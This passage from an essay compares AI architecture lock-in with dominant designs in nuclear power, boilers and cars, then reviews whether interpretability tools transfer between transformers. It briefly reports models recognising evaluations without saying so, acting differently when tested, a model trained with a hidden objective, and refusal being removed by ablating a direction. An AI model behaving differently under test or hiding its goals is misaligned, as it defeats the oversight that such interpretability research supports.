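Some of its reasons were about quality. In small experiments, the hybrid matched full attention on the usual benchmarks, but at a larger scale it was clearly worse at multi-step reasoning. The team could design new tests to detect this weakness, but couldn't be sure the tests would still work on an even larger model, and each large experiment was expensive.

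Other reasons were about the surrounding software. When many users' prompts begin with the same long instructions, a company running an ordinary transformer can store the keys and values for those instructions and reuse them. If two prompts share only the first half of the instructions, it can reuse that half. A linear attention layer keeps only its latest running state, so the company must have saved a copy from the point where the shared text ends. A similar problem arises with speculative decoding, in which a small model guesses several tokens and the large model checks them together. After a wrong guess, an ordinary transformer can delete the last few cache entries, but a linear attention layer must restore an earlier copy of its state. MiniMax also found that linear attention was more sensitive to low-precision storage and left much of a GPU's computing power unused unless it was heavily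 optimised.

The quality problem is a reason to favour full attention on merit. The software problems are partly historical, because engineers built these systems for transformers, and such problems tend to shrink over time. MiniMax itself expected linear attention to become more attractive as texts grew longer and computing power became scarcer.

Moonshot, Alibaba and Nvidia made a different choice and have all released large hybrids since then. An industry locked in to full attention would not have produced these models. They don't prove that MiniMax was wrong about its own model, though, because the newer linear layers are better than the ones it had used.

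### Benchmarks and the narrowing of research

So far the alternatives have all been neural networks trained on huge amounts of text. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) examines how the field narrowed to such networks. It traces AI research from the 1950s to 2021 using interviews, archives and computational analysis.

In their account, early AI researchers had freedom and many competing theories, but no agreed way of telling which was making progress. After funding collapsed in the 1980s, the US government pushed the field towards benchmarks, which are shared datasets with a score for accuracy. Benchmarks helped newcomers see what counted as progress and funders see what they were getting. But a method earned no extra points for being easier to explain or using less energy. When large datasets and GPUs became available, deep learning could raise the scores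 faster than anything else, and technology companies had the money and data to scale it up.

Koch and Peterson stress how fast the field advanced once it gave up much of its independence, and see this as a challenge to the idea that science needs undirected exploration. Their history can't show that the abandoned approaches would have done better, but it does explain how a safer design could lose without anyone deciding against it. Researchers who improved accuracy by two points would get more recognition than those who made a model much easier to understand.

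The hybrids, looped models and diffusion models released since 2021 are all large neural networks, so they do not count against Koch and Peterson's account. Developers have explored more architectures, but within the approach that Koch and Peterson describe. Benchmarks can also make a new architecture look better than it is. MiniMax's hybrid, for example, looked as good as full attention on standard benchmarks.

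Fishman and Hancox-Li ask whether the narrowing might be good for science anyway. Physicists value theories that explain many things at once, and some AI researchers hoped for something similar when transformers spread from language to images and proteins. Fishman and Hancox-Li examine three reasons for valuing unity in science and find that none carries over easily to AI.

Physics can unify different phenomena because they involve the same particles and forces. The equivalent for AI would be a basic structure shared by neural networks and brains. But engineers have repeatedly chosen what works over what is biologically realistic, and the transformer did not come from the study of the brain.

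A unified theory can also explain laws that scientists had discovered separately, as the kinetic theory of gases does. A transformer that can both translate and do arithmetic might use shared mechanisms for both, or it might be more like two separate models combined. In the second case, we would learn nothing about its arithmetic by understanding how it translates. The remaining reason is simplicity, but that gain is doubtful because one model that replaces ten is usually far more complicated than any of them.

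They also point out that agreement between methods is weaker evidence if every method is a transformer. Scientists trust a result more when different methods agree on it, even if they aren't sure which method is reliable.

The evidence since 2022 is mixed. General-purpose models have taken over more tasks, which is the kind of unification that worried them. They also feared that a lack of tools and rewards would keep researchers from developing alternatives, but for alternatives to attention layers this has been less of an obstacle than they expected. The barriers they describe are still high for methods outside deep learning, such as their example of a Bayesian image classifier.

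### Is AI locked in?

AI is not locked into using full attention in every layer. A better-performing alternative appeared, researchers tested it at moderate scale in 2024, and by 2026 several major developers were using versions of it. That is roughly what Liebowitz and Margolis would predict.

One reason is that the companies are large. Arthur's adopters each choose once, and none benefits from the improvements their choice brings to others. A leading AI company trains many models and keeps much of what it learns, so it can pay for the early, unrewarding stages of a new design and profit from the later ones, much like the owner of technology B. Companies can also reuse some of their old investment, as Google did when it converted Gemma 4 into DiffusionGemma.

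It's harder to say whether AI is locked into deep learning, or into using some attention in its models. Switching would certainly be expensive, but nobody has shown that a different approach works better at scale, so there is no good evidence of third-degree path dependence. There might be a better approach that nobody has developed, but that would be second-degree path dependence at most, or just a hypothetical history that can't be tested.

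All of this concerns performance and cost, which companies have stronger reasons to care about than safety. Suppose a new architecture was much easier to inspect but cost 20% more to run. A company that adopted it would pay all of the extra cost, while most of the benefit would go to people who were not its customers. Liebowitz and Margolis's argument works only if the people who gain from a better design will pay for it, and members of the public can't easily do that. Companies could therefore know about a safer architecture for years and still not use it. This makes harmful lock-in more likely for safety than for performance, although showing that it has happened would require an actual architecture that is safer and affordable.

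Regulation could make it harder for an industry to leave a worse design. Liebowitz and Margolis (1998), in *Path Dependence*, limit their conclusions to private markets and say less is known about other settings. They expect any path dependence to be stronger in law, where judges deliberately follow precedent. A company can make money by switching to a better architecture, but a regulator with an approved test for transformers gains very little by replacing that test.

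## What did dominant designs do for safety in earlier industries?

In nuclear power, one design became dominant early, and US regulators wrote their rules around it. Developers of other reactors then had to seek approval under rules that did not fit their designs. France offers a long record of deliberate standardisation because it built almost its whole fleet from a few closely related designs.

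### How the light-water reactor won

A reactor needs a coolant to carry heat away from the fuel. Most designs also need a moderator, a material that slows neutrons so they split more uranium atoms. A light-water reactor uses ordinary water for both. Its rivals in the 1950s used heavy water, or graphite with a gas coolant. Gas-cooled reactors seemed likely to dominate at first, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Pressuring light water*.

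Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, traces the dominance of light-water reactors largely to the US Navy. The Navy wanted a compact reactor for submarines and funded light-water designs. When the government wanted a civilian power station quickly, it turned to the Navy's team, whose plant at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, started up in 1957. Light water therefore had a long head start when electricity companies were ready to buy. In the mid-1960s General Electric and Westinghouse sold a series of light-water plants at fixed prices and absorbed the overruns. Buyers took the low prices as a sign that the technology was ready, and ordered dozens more.

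This resembles Arthur's model, in which each adoption makes the next more likely. Liebowitz and Margolis replied to Arthur that the owner of a better technology can pay its first users to switch. General Electric and Westinghouse complicate that reply because they paid their first users to adopt the technology that was already ahead.

Cowan reports that many considered light-water reactors inferior. The safety argument against them is that fuel keeps giving off heat after the reactor shuts down, at first about 6% of full power, and if cooling fails, a light-water core can melt within hours. In some gas-cooled designs, a large mass of graphite warms up slowly, which gives the operators more time. *The Political Economy of Nuclear Reactors and Safety* argues that path dependence kept engineers from developing a safer reactor even after severe accidents.

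But the rival designs also had problems. Britain's advanced gas-cooled reactors ran far over budget, and Fort St. Vrain, a gas-cooled plant in Colorado, was out of service for much of its life before it closed in 1989. These designs might have done better with the Navy's funding, but as with the electric car, nobody can test that.

A common design can let one plant's near miss protect the others, but only if their operators learn about it. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling water. The reactor was at low power and came to no harm. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which had designed the reactor, urged the company to warn its other customers, but no clear warning reached the operators of the Babcock & Wilcox reactor at Three Mile Island. In March 1979 a relief valve stuck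 open there, the operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

### Licensing rules written for one reactor

All commercial power reactors now running in the United States are light-water reactors. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licensed them under two sets of rules, Part 50 and Part 52, which are largely tailored to large light-water plants, as Orrick's *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026) explains.

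For example, a long-standing rule on emergency cooling limits the temperature of the metal tubes around the fuel to 2,200°F (about 1,200°C) during a loss of coolant. The tubes are made of a zirconium alloy, which reacts quickly with steam at higher temperatures, becoming brittle and releasing hydrogen. The rule works very well for light-water reactors because it turns the goal of keeping the core intact into a number that engineers can calculate. But some molten-salt reactors have no tubes because the fuel is dissolved in the coolant, so the limit can't be applied to them.

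The rule doesn't forbid such a reactor, because it covers only light-water designs. The developer and the NRC have to work out, case by case, what would give equivalent protection. This is slow but possible, and in 2023 the NRC approved construction of Hermes, a test reactor cooled by molten salt, under Part 50.

Congress told the NRC in 2019 to write rules that would work for any reactor technology, and the resulting rule, Part 53, took effect on April 29, 2026. In it, the NRC (2026) acknowledges that its existing requirements were developed mainly around light-water reactors. Part 53 gives developers more freedom over design and operation if they can justify their choices with a risk analysis. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) notes that the rule is optional and leaves the older pathways in place.

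Those pathways may change too. The NRC issued Part 53 during a wholesale revision of its regulations under an executive order, according to K&L Gates' *Navigating Nuclear* (2026). It is too soon to tell whether Part 53 will bring other kinds of reactor into use. Even under neutral rules, light-water reactors keep an advantage, because a risk analysis needs data on how often parts fail. They have decades of such data from hundreds of plants, while a new design has almost none.

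### What France gained by standardising

From the early 1970s to 2000, France built 58 pressurised-water reactors, a type of light-water reactor, starting from proven American designs. On completion, they supplied close to 80% of the country's electricity, according to Grubler's *The French Pressurized Water Reactor Program*. One state-controlled company, EDF, managed the construction and ran all of them. American utilities, by contrast, hired many firms to build many different models.

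Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel (2013) compared the two countries in *Nuclear reactors' construction costs*. The figures below are in 2010 euros per kilowatt of capacity and leave out interest during construction.

| | Early plant | Late plant |
|---|---|---|
| France | 920 (Tricastin 3 and 4, 1980) | 2,200 (Chooz 1 and 2, 2000) |
| United States | 600 (Turkey Point 3, 1972) | 8,500 (Shoreham, 1989) |

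French costs rose despite standardisation. Liu, He and colleagues (2025) attribute the increase to larger and more complex designs. American costs rose much faster, but partly because regulation became stricter after Three Mile Island, so the gap between the countries doesn't measure the effect of standardisation.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel tried to isolate that effect with a statistical model of 128 construction projects. A firm's experience with a reactor model made its next unit of that model cheaper. They report a 12.4% saving on the second unit, but their estimate that cost falls 0.124% for each 1% rise in experience implies a saving of about 8% when experience doubles. Other firms' experience with the same model made no measurable difference, and a firm's own experience with other models was associated with slightly longer construction times. So experience with a shared design lowered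 costs only when the same firm built it again.

Countries also built reactors faster when they had fewer models under construction at once. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel suggest that this is partly because a safety authority has to assess each model separately. Their suggestion is the closest the nuclear record comes to the claim that a common architecture makes safety standards easier to apply, but they did not measure the regulators' workload.

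The benefits continued after construction. *The Effect of Industrial Structure on Learning by Doing in Nuclear Power Plant Operation* (Lester, 1993) found that American plants performed worse because the country had several types of light-water technology and few sites with more than one reactor. French plants gained from having similar designs and several reactors per site.

### The cracks of 2021

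In late 2021, inspectors at Civaux 1, a reactor that first supplied electricity in 1997, were checking a weld for damage from repeated heating and cooling. They instead found stress corrosion, which cracks a susceptible metal under tension in a corrosive environment. The weld was on a stainless steel pipe that would carry emergency cooling water into the reactor. ASN, then the French nuclear safety authority, says nobody had expected such cracks there because this steel is considered resistant.

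Civaux 1 was one of four reactors that shared a design, called N4, so EDF knew where to look next. The other three had similar defects, as did Penly 1, which belonged to a different series. EDF shut down all four N4 reactors and brought forward inspections elsewhere. Nuclear Engineering International (2022) reported that by May 2022 EDF had 12 reactors out of service for corrosion checks.

EDF eventually named 16 of its 56 reactors as the most sensitive: the four N4 reactors and the 12 P'4 reactors. The grid operator, RTE (2023), called the cracking a generic fault in the fleet's newest reactors. ASN says the main factors were the layout of the pipes and the stresses from heat within them. In some layouts, hot water lies above cooler water in the same pipe, which strains the welds. The older reactors are also pressurised-water reactors, but most have a different layout and proved less susceptible.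 The fault was therefore associated with pipe layouts that only some of the reactors shared, and the general reactor type was a poor guide to which ones had it.

French nuclear output fell by 81.7 terawatt-hours, or 23%, to 279 terawatt-hours in 2022, according to EDF's *Universal Registration Document 2022*. Banque de France's *Solde énergétique en 2022* (2023) attributes a loss of 82 terawatt-hours to the ten reactors that EDF stopped for repairs. That would account for the entire fall, which is probably too much to blame on corrosion alone, since EDF was also catching up on maintenance delayed by the pandemic. RTE's *Bilan électrique 2022* (2023) shows that an average of 54% of the fleet's capacity was available, compared with 73% in 2015–2019. France became a net importer of electricity for the first time since 1980.

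No pipe broke, and in that sense the safety system worked. But it took away a large part of the country's power supply in a year when Russia's invasion of Ukraine had already made energy scarce. ASN had warned in 2013 that the grid needed enough spare capacity to cope with a generic fault. Without this margin, the regulator of a standardised fleet may have to choose between allowing reactors it has doubts about to run and accepting power cuts.

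Simon (2024) describes the technical response in *Stress Corrosion Cracking in French Reactors*. By early 2024 inspectors had checked 972 welds and found 54 cracks more than 2 millimetres deep. The deepest, at Penly 1, was 23 millimetres, in a type of pipe whose walls are usually 20 to 25 millimetres thick. Builders had repaired that weld during construction, which suggested a cause unrelated to the pipe's layout. EDF had meanwhile decided to replace the affected pipework on every P'4 reactor, cracked or not. The inspection programme also covers a sample of welds that should be safe according to current theory, to test that theory.

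### When should an industry standardise?

*Standardization, Diversity and Learning* (1996), by Paul David and Geoffrey Rothwell, models the choice between building one design repeatedly and building several, with nuclear power as the main example. An industry learns to build a design well by repeating it, but learns which design is best by building several. Each reactor can contribute fully to only one of these kinds of learning.

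A simplified example with invented numbers shows how the two pull against each other. Suppose a country will build 20 reactors. The first unit of any design costs 10 to build, and repeats cost 9. The lifetime running cost of a design is unknown until somebody builds it, and is equally likely to be anything from 10 to 16. The country builds one unit each of n designs, sees how they run, and uses the best for all the rest. The expected running cost of the best of n designs is 10 + 6/(n + 1), so the expected total is

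total = 180 + n + 13n + (20 − n)(10 + 6/(n + 1))

| Designs tried first | Construction | Running costs | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | 260 | 441 |
| 2 | 182 | 242 | 424 |
| 5 | 185 | 230 | 415 |
| 10 | 190 | 235 | 425 |
| 20 | 200 | 260 | 460 |

Five trials are best here. If the country were building only six reactors, two would be best, because fewer later reactors would benefit from the results. If all the designs had nearly the same running cost, the country should standardise at once.

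Rothwell (2001), in *Standardization, Diversity, and Learning in China's Nuclear Power Program*, applied the original model to China, which was then buying reactors from Chinese, French, Canadian and Russian suppliers. The mix looked wasteful and resulted partly from how China financed the plants. Rothwell argued that it could still be a sensible first stage if China made a deliberate effort to learn from it, which might mean operating the plants before choosing a standard. An older study, DeLeon's (1976) *A Cross-National Comparison of Nuclear Reactor Development Strategies*, gives some support for experimenting first. It found that the most successful of six countries had typically developed several types of reactor. France itself built gas-cooled reactors before it turned to American designs.

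Trials do not reveal everything that matters, although the example assumes they do. They would reveal a design's fuel consumption within a few years, but the flaw at Civaux took about 24 years to come to light, long after France had finished building. No practical trial is long enough to catch faults that appear this slowly. Variety helps with them in a different way, which the example leaves out, by limiting how much of the fleet a hidden fault can affect. France had some of this protection by accident, because its engineers had changed the pipe layout between series.

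### Steam boilers

Boilers were exploding long before anyone agreed on how to build them. In April 1865, boilers on the Mississippi steamboat *Sultana* blew up and killed more than 1,100 people. Congress had required inspections and pressure tests on passenger steamboats since 1852, but factory boilers came under state law, and most states had few or no rules for them.

In March 1905 a boiler exploded at the Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, and killed 58 people. Investigators blamed a crack in a lap seam, a widely used joint in which one edge of the steel plate overlaps the other. The overlap makes the shell slightly out of round, so the metal beside the joint flexes each time the pressure changes. Cracks start underneath, where an inspector can't see them, so a boiler could pass inspection even when it was close to bursting.

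Massachusetts issued rules for building boilers within a few years, and Ohio followed. Manufacturers faced the prospect of a different rulebook in every state, and the American Society of Mechanical Engineers set up a committee in 1911 to write a common one. The first edition dates from 1914. It required stronger joints, with cover plates on both sides, for all but the smaller shells. It also set the maximum working pressure of a cylindrical shell with a formula:

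P = (S × t × E) / (R × F)

S is the tensile strength of the steel, t the thickness of the plate, E the seam's strength as a fraction of the solid plate's, R the inside radius and F a safety factor, usually 5. With steel of 55,000 pounds per square inch, a half-inch plate, a seam 80% as strong as the plate and a radius of 30 inches, the limit is about 147 pounds per square inch.

The formula holds for any cylinder, so the code could cover hundreds of manufacturers without making them all build the same boiler. Framing the choice as one design or many tends to obscure this kind of standardisation. Explosions became much rarer over the following decades even as working pressures rose, though better steel and regular inspections by insurers also helped. One limitation was that the code did not accept welded drums for power boilers until the early 1930s, when engineers had found ways to check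 the inside of a weld.

### Cars

The basic design of the American car had settled by the late 1920s, with a closed steel body, a petrol engine in front and a driver behind a steering wheel. In 1966, when about 51,000 people died on US roads, Congress passed a law that led to the first general federal safety standards. They applied to cars built from January 1968.

During those four decades, most safety campaigns concentrated on drivers and roads. They had some success, as deaths fell from about 24 per 100 million vehicle-miles in 1921 to 5.5 in 1966. But some of the danger came from features that all the manufacturers shared. The steering column was a rigid shaft pointing at the driver's chest, and in a frontal crash it could move backwards and impale him. Every make had one, so comparing death rates between makes would not have exposed the problem. Researchers who studied how crashes injured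 people, and later Ralph Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), drew attention to the car itself.

Many of the new rules were performance standards. One limited the steering column's backward movement to five inches in a 30-mile-an-hour crash into a barrier, and let manufacturers decide how to meet the limit. A common layout made such tests easy to write, because the regulator knew where the driver would sit and what he would hit. By 2023 the death rate had fallen to about 1.3 per 100 million vehicle-miles. Better roads, faster medical care and less drunk driving account for some of this, but the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration estimated in 2015 that safety technology in vehicles had saved more than 600,000 lives since 1960. Almost all of these improvements, including seat belts, airbags and collapsible steering columns, fitted the existing design, which is good evidence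 that a dominant design can become much safer without being replaced.

Several crash standards were still written for the layout when companies began to develop driverless vehicles with no steering wheel. The standards referred to a driver's seat and steering controls that these vehicles would not have. The agency amended them in 2022.

### How far does the analogy go?

The French cracks slightly weaken the objection that reactors and boilers fail by known physics and AI models don't. Engineers knew about stress corrosion but didn't expect it in those pipes, and in 2024 Simon still described the root cause as very difficult to understand. Inspectors could look at the parts, but they found the first crack while looking for something else, and EDF had to develop a new ultrasonic method to measure the cracks' depth.

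Dangerous tendencies in a language model are still much harder to identify and measure than cracks in a pipe. Once EDF had cut out a pipe, nobody disputed that it was cracked, and engineers could calculate that a flaw of roughly 5 to 7 millimetres was critical. A researcher can read every weight in a language model, but there is no agreed description of what a dangerous tendency would look like in them, and no formula like the boilermakers' for how much of it is tolerable. A shared architecture doesn't provide either. The boiler code worked because the people who wrote it understood pressure vessels, and a common code for transformers written today could specify much less.

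Unlike a weld in a pipe, an AI model can also behave differently when it is being tested. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. Software made the same problem possible in cars. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars had detected emissions tests and made the engines run more cleanly during them. Regulators responded by adding tests on the road.

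The comparison is harder to judge because developers replace AI models within months, while a reactor runs for 40 years or more. Fast replacement should make a bad design easier to escape, and a developer can withdraw or retrain a faulty model much faster than EDF can replace pipes. A developer can also run a model millions of times before release, which nobody can do with a reactor. But a model in service for six months never gets the equivalent of a reactor's ten-year inspection. The transformer, which dates from 2017, has lasted far longer than any product built on it. If a model's successor has the same architecture and much of the same training data, a fault that develops slowly or is rarely triggered can pass from one to the next without anyone having watched any one model for long.

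Some of these industries' lessons don't depend on physics or on slow replacement. The French fault was tied to a pipe layout and the Grover explosion to a type of seam, so an authority that wants to trace a fault needs to know which products share which parts. An AI register that recorded only "transformer" would be of little use for this, as would a reactor register that recorded only "pressurised-water reactor". Incidents also have to be shared. The warning from Davis-Besse didn't help Three Mile Island because nobody passed it on, and a shared architecture wouldn't help AI developers who kept their incidents to themselves.

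EDF could shut down its reactors because France could import power and cut its consumption. Similarly, a regulator who finds a serious fault in a widely used AI model will realistically be able to order its withdrawal only if its users have something else to switch to.

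## Do interpretability tools carry over from one transformer to another?

The boiler code could cover hundreds of manufacturers because one formula held for every cylinder. Transformers also have parts in common, including the residual stream, so a tool that reads the stream in one model might work in others. Suppose a team has learned to detect lying in one of Meta's Llama models and wants to do the same in Google's Gemma. Four things could carry over:

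- The method, meaning the recipe for building the detector.
- The software that runs the recipe and extracts the model's internal activity.
- The trained artefact, which here is the detector itself, with all its numbers.
- The finding, for example that lying is easiest to detect in the middle layers.

Interpretability methods and software usually carry over from one transformer to another with little work, findings carry over less reliably, and trained artefacts such as detectors usually don't carry over. An inspector would gain most from reusable artefacts, because one certified detector could then check every company's models. If only the method carries over, someone has to build and test a new detector for each model.

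### Directions

Activations are the vectors a model computes as it runs. Many concepts seem to correspond to a direction in the space of activations, and the simplest way to find one is to subtract one average activation from another. Real activations have thousands of numbers, but suppose a model's have only two. Two harmless requests produce (0, 3) and (2, 1), which average (1, 2). Two harmful requests produce (3, 7) and (5, 5), which average (4, 6). Subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one gives (3, 4), and dividing that by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8).

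This direction can serve as a probe, a detector that turns an activation into a score. The probe multiplies each activation by the direction, number by number, and adds the results. The scores are 2.4 and 2.0 for the harmless requests and 7.4 and 7.0 for the harmful ones, so a threshold of 4.7 separates the two groups. The direction can also steer the model. Adding five times (0.6, 0.8) to the harmless activation (0, 3) turns it into (3, 7), so the model should now treat that request as harmful.

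Arditi, Obeso and colleagues used this method on 13 open chat models from several families in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). Removing the direction mostly stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The method and the finding carried over between models, but the researchers had to compute a new direction for each one. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger et al., 2025) later complicated the finding by identifying several independent directions that control refusal within one model.

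Copying the numbers from one model to another doesn't work because training starts from random weights, and nothing determines what each position in the vector represents. Models also differ in vector length and scale. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, report that the variance of each number within a class of texts averages about 0.01 in a Llama model and between 4,000 and 7,000 in a Gemma model.

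### Translating between models

If the town is the same, a conversion formula should exist. Researchers run two models, A and B, on the same ordinary text and fit a matrix M and an offset b so that

activation in B ≈ M × (activation in A) + b

They can then convert a direction from A and try it in B, without labelled examples of the concept from B. Sadeghi and Becker did this with 12,800 neutral texts and three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters: Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3.5 (a hybrid). They tested directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment.

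They measured probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen text with the concept higher than a randomly chosen text without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The converted probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. For example, if the model's own probe scores 0.97, a converted probe that keeps 85% scores about 0.90. Steering carried over less reliably. The converted directions had 44–93% of the effect of the target model's own directions, and did worse than the converted probes in 11 of 12 comparisons. Some of this loss may come from the conversion, which was less accurate on the test texts than on neutral text.

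Even within one model, the direction that best detected a concept was not the best one for changing it. For truthfulness, the best probe moved the model's answers only 21–64% as much as the simple difference of averages did. Proof that a company can detect a tendency in its model therefore doesn't establish that it can correct it.

Directions that represent emotions in one model that handles images and text can carry over to another, but some need converting first. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) compared several such models. In pairs that included Ministral-3, the directions for the same emotion had almost no similarity before conversion. After a conversion fitted on pictures of neutral faces, the similarity rose to 0.64–0.72 (1 would be identical), and a direction from either model could steer the other. Qwen3-VL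 and InternVL3.5 had similar directions even without conversion, probably because they share a base model rather than because they share an architecture, since many InternVL3.5 models are built on Qwen3 language models.

Conversion also works between small and large models of one family. In *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025), directions from Llama 3 models with 1 and 3 billion parameters steered the 8-billion-parameter model mostly as its own directions did. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* (2025) proposes this as a general way to steer large models using small ones. But conversion can fail without an obvious reason. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025), Chen, Merullo and colleagues took directions that make a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model answer in a particular language and converted them for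 the 9-billion-parameter model. The converted directions worked well for some languages and poorly for others.

### Sparse autoencoders

To subtract averages, researchers have to know what they are looking for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that looks for directions without being told which concepts matter. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, describe how Google trained a large set of them:

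1. Run the language model on a lot of text and collect the activations at one place in one layer.
2. Multiply each activation x by an encoder matrix, add an offset, and set every result below a threshold to zero. This gives a long list f of feature strengths, with between about 16,000 and a million entries, nearly all of them zero.
3. Multiply f by a decoder matrix and add another offset to get x̂, an attempt to rebuild x. Each column of the decoder matrix is the direction for one feature.
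4. Compute the loss, adjust both matrices, the offsets and the thresholds to reduce it, and repeat.

The loss is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₀

The first term is the squared error of the rebuilt activation. In the second, ‖f‖₀ is the number of nonzero features, and λ is the penalty for each one. If λ is 0.001, using one more feature lowers the total only if it reduces the squared error by more than 0.001. Without this penalty, the autoencoder could copy activations almost perfectly using thousands of features at once, and none of them would need to mean anything. Google's autoencoders mostly use between 10 and 150 features at a time.

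After training, a language model usually labels each feature based on the texts that activate it most. One feature might respond to legal citations and another to adverbs of frequency.

The decoder's columns are directions in one layer of one model, so a new model normally needs new autoencoders and new labels. The five sizes of Gemma 3 have 188 layers in total, and Google trained several autoencoders at each of three places in every layer, or 564 places in all. It then made versions for the chat models. For its first, smaller release of autoencoders, Google DeepMind (2024) used about 15% as much computation as training Gemma 2 9B had taken, and stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

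Refitting takes much less training when the models are closely related. McDougall and colleagues made autoencoders for chat models by taking those for the corresponding base models and training them further on chat conversations. They did this instead of training from scratch because earlier work had found that most features carry over from base model to chat model.

Models of different sizes have less in common. When Chen and colleagues converted autoencoders from the smaller Gemma 2 model to the larger one, the converted autoencoders left 21–42% of the variance in the activations unexplained. Still, in a pair of small Pythia models, an autoencoder whose training started from a converted one reached about 90% explained variance with 30–50% less computation than one trained from scratch.

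### One set of features for several models

A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that takes activations from two models as input. Both models process the same text, and the crosscoder reconstructs their activations from a single set of features, using a separate decoder for each model. If a feature has a long decoder vector for one model and a near-zero one for the other, it is probably specific to the first model. An inspector could use this to find what is new in a model without examining everything it shares with its predecessor.

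*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) was the first study to apply crosscoders to different model families. Researchers had previously used them only to compare a base model with its fine-tuned version. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen3-8B and in a DeepSeek model derived from it, one for American exceptionalism in a Llama model, and a mechanism for refusing copyrighted material in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. All three seem to come from training data and company policy, so a regulator who knew only that these models were transformers would have had no reason to expect them.

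Crosscoders can also produce false differences between models. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) showed that the original training loss can make a feature look unique to one model when both have it.

*SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) trained one dictionary of features for four models from different families, each with about a billion parameters. The models split text into different tokens, so the researchers first had to find the points where all four had processed exactly the same words. The shared dictionary explained 80.3% of the variance on average, compared with 83.1% for four separate autoencoders. Of the 128 strongest features from each model's encoder for the same piece of text, about 59 were common to all four.

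Ognev and colleagues could then freeze the dictionary and add a new model by training only an encoder and a decoder for it. When they left out each of the four models in turn and added it back, the result was about 98% as good as a dedicated autoencoder on average. This is the closest researchers have come to a reusable artefact, since a label written for one model can apply to another.

There are two reasons for caution besides the small size of the models. First, only about a tenth of the labels were clear enough to pass the researchers' quality check, although separate autoencoders did no better. Second, a shared feature did not always have the same effect in different models. Across models, scores for how well a label described the texts that activate a feature had a correlation of about 0.92, but scores for whether changing the feature had the expected effect had a correlation of only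 0.37. Sadeghi and Becker's results also suggest that methods for reading a model carry over more easily than methods for changing it.

Similar features in separately trained models may come as much from similar training text as from the transformer architecture. "The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" predicts that capable models of many kinds will come to represent the world in similar ways.

### Shared software

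Software carries over most easily. TransformerLens, a free library that Neel Nanda started in 2022, gives corresponding parts of different transformers the same names, so code that reads the residual stream after layer 10 of GPT-2 needs few changes to do the same in Llama. However, its maintainers have to add support for each new kind of model. Another library, nnsight, works directly with a model's original code, so it can handle a new model sooner, but users have to find out what the developer called each part.

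Published autoencoders also have a common format. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* page shows how to load the autoencoders there with SAELens, a library that can also load many other groups' autoencoders. All this saves researchers a lot of time, which is a benefit of convergence. But it only helps people who have the weights, so an outside inspector can't use any of it on a closed model unless the company grants access.

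### Natural language autoencoders

A feature label is short and may be wrong, and someone has to piece many of them together. In May 2026 Anthropic published a method that describes an activation in ordinary sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two models together. The verbaliser starts as a copy of the model under study. It receives an activation in place of a word and writes a description of it. The reconstructor, which starts as a copy of the same model's earlier layers, sees only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. If h is the activation, z the description and R(z) the rebuilt version, training minimises the average of

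‖h − R(z)‖²

This formula doesn't require the description to be true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries written by Claude. The finished autoencoders explained 60–80% of the variance.

Anthropic used the method to examine Claude Opus 4.6 before release. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that it had internally represented the user as a native Russian speaker long before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training examples whose prompts had been translated into English but whose answers had not. They also found signs that the model recognised tests. On 10 of 16 evaluations, the descriptions contained such signs in more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned the possibility in its own text.

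In another test, AI agents had to find the hidden objective of a model that researchers had trained to misbehave. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could succeed without seeing the training data, while sparse autoencoders did not reliably help. But the natural language autoencoder revealed the underlying objective when fitted just before the middle of the model and not when fitted two-thirds of the way through.

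The method has carried over to several Claude models and to open models from other companies, but each model gets its own autoencoder. For the open model Gemma 3 27B, the main stage of training took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, which is cheap for a large company. Using the autoencoder is more of a problem, because it takes about 500 tokens to describe each activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it impractical to describe every token of a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens. They also report that an autoencoder works well on other fine-tuned versions of the same model, though they did not study this carefully.

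Later work suggests that a model that reads another model's activations need not be a copy of it. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter model decoded the activations of larger models better than readers built from those models did. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) uses an adapter to let one model label another's sparse autoencoder features.

The main objection is that a description can identify an activation without being true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment with a similar system, in which the descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Simple linear probes still classified the same activations better than the descriptions did. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the same objection in its title.

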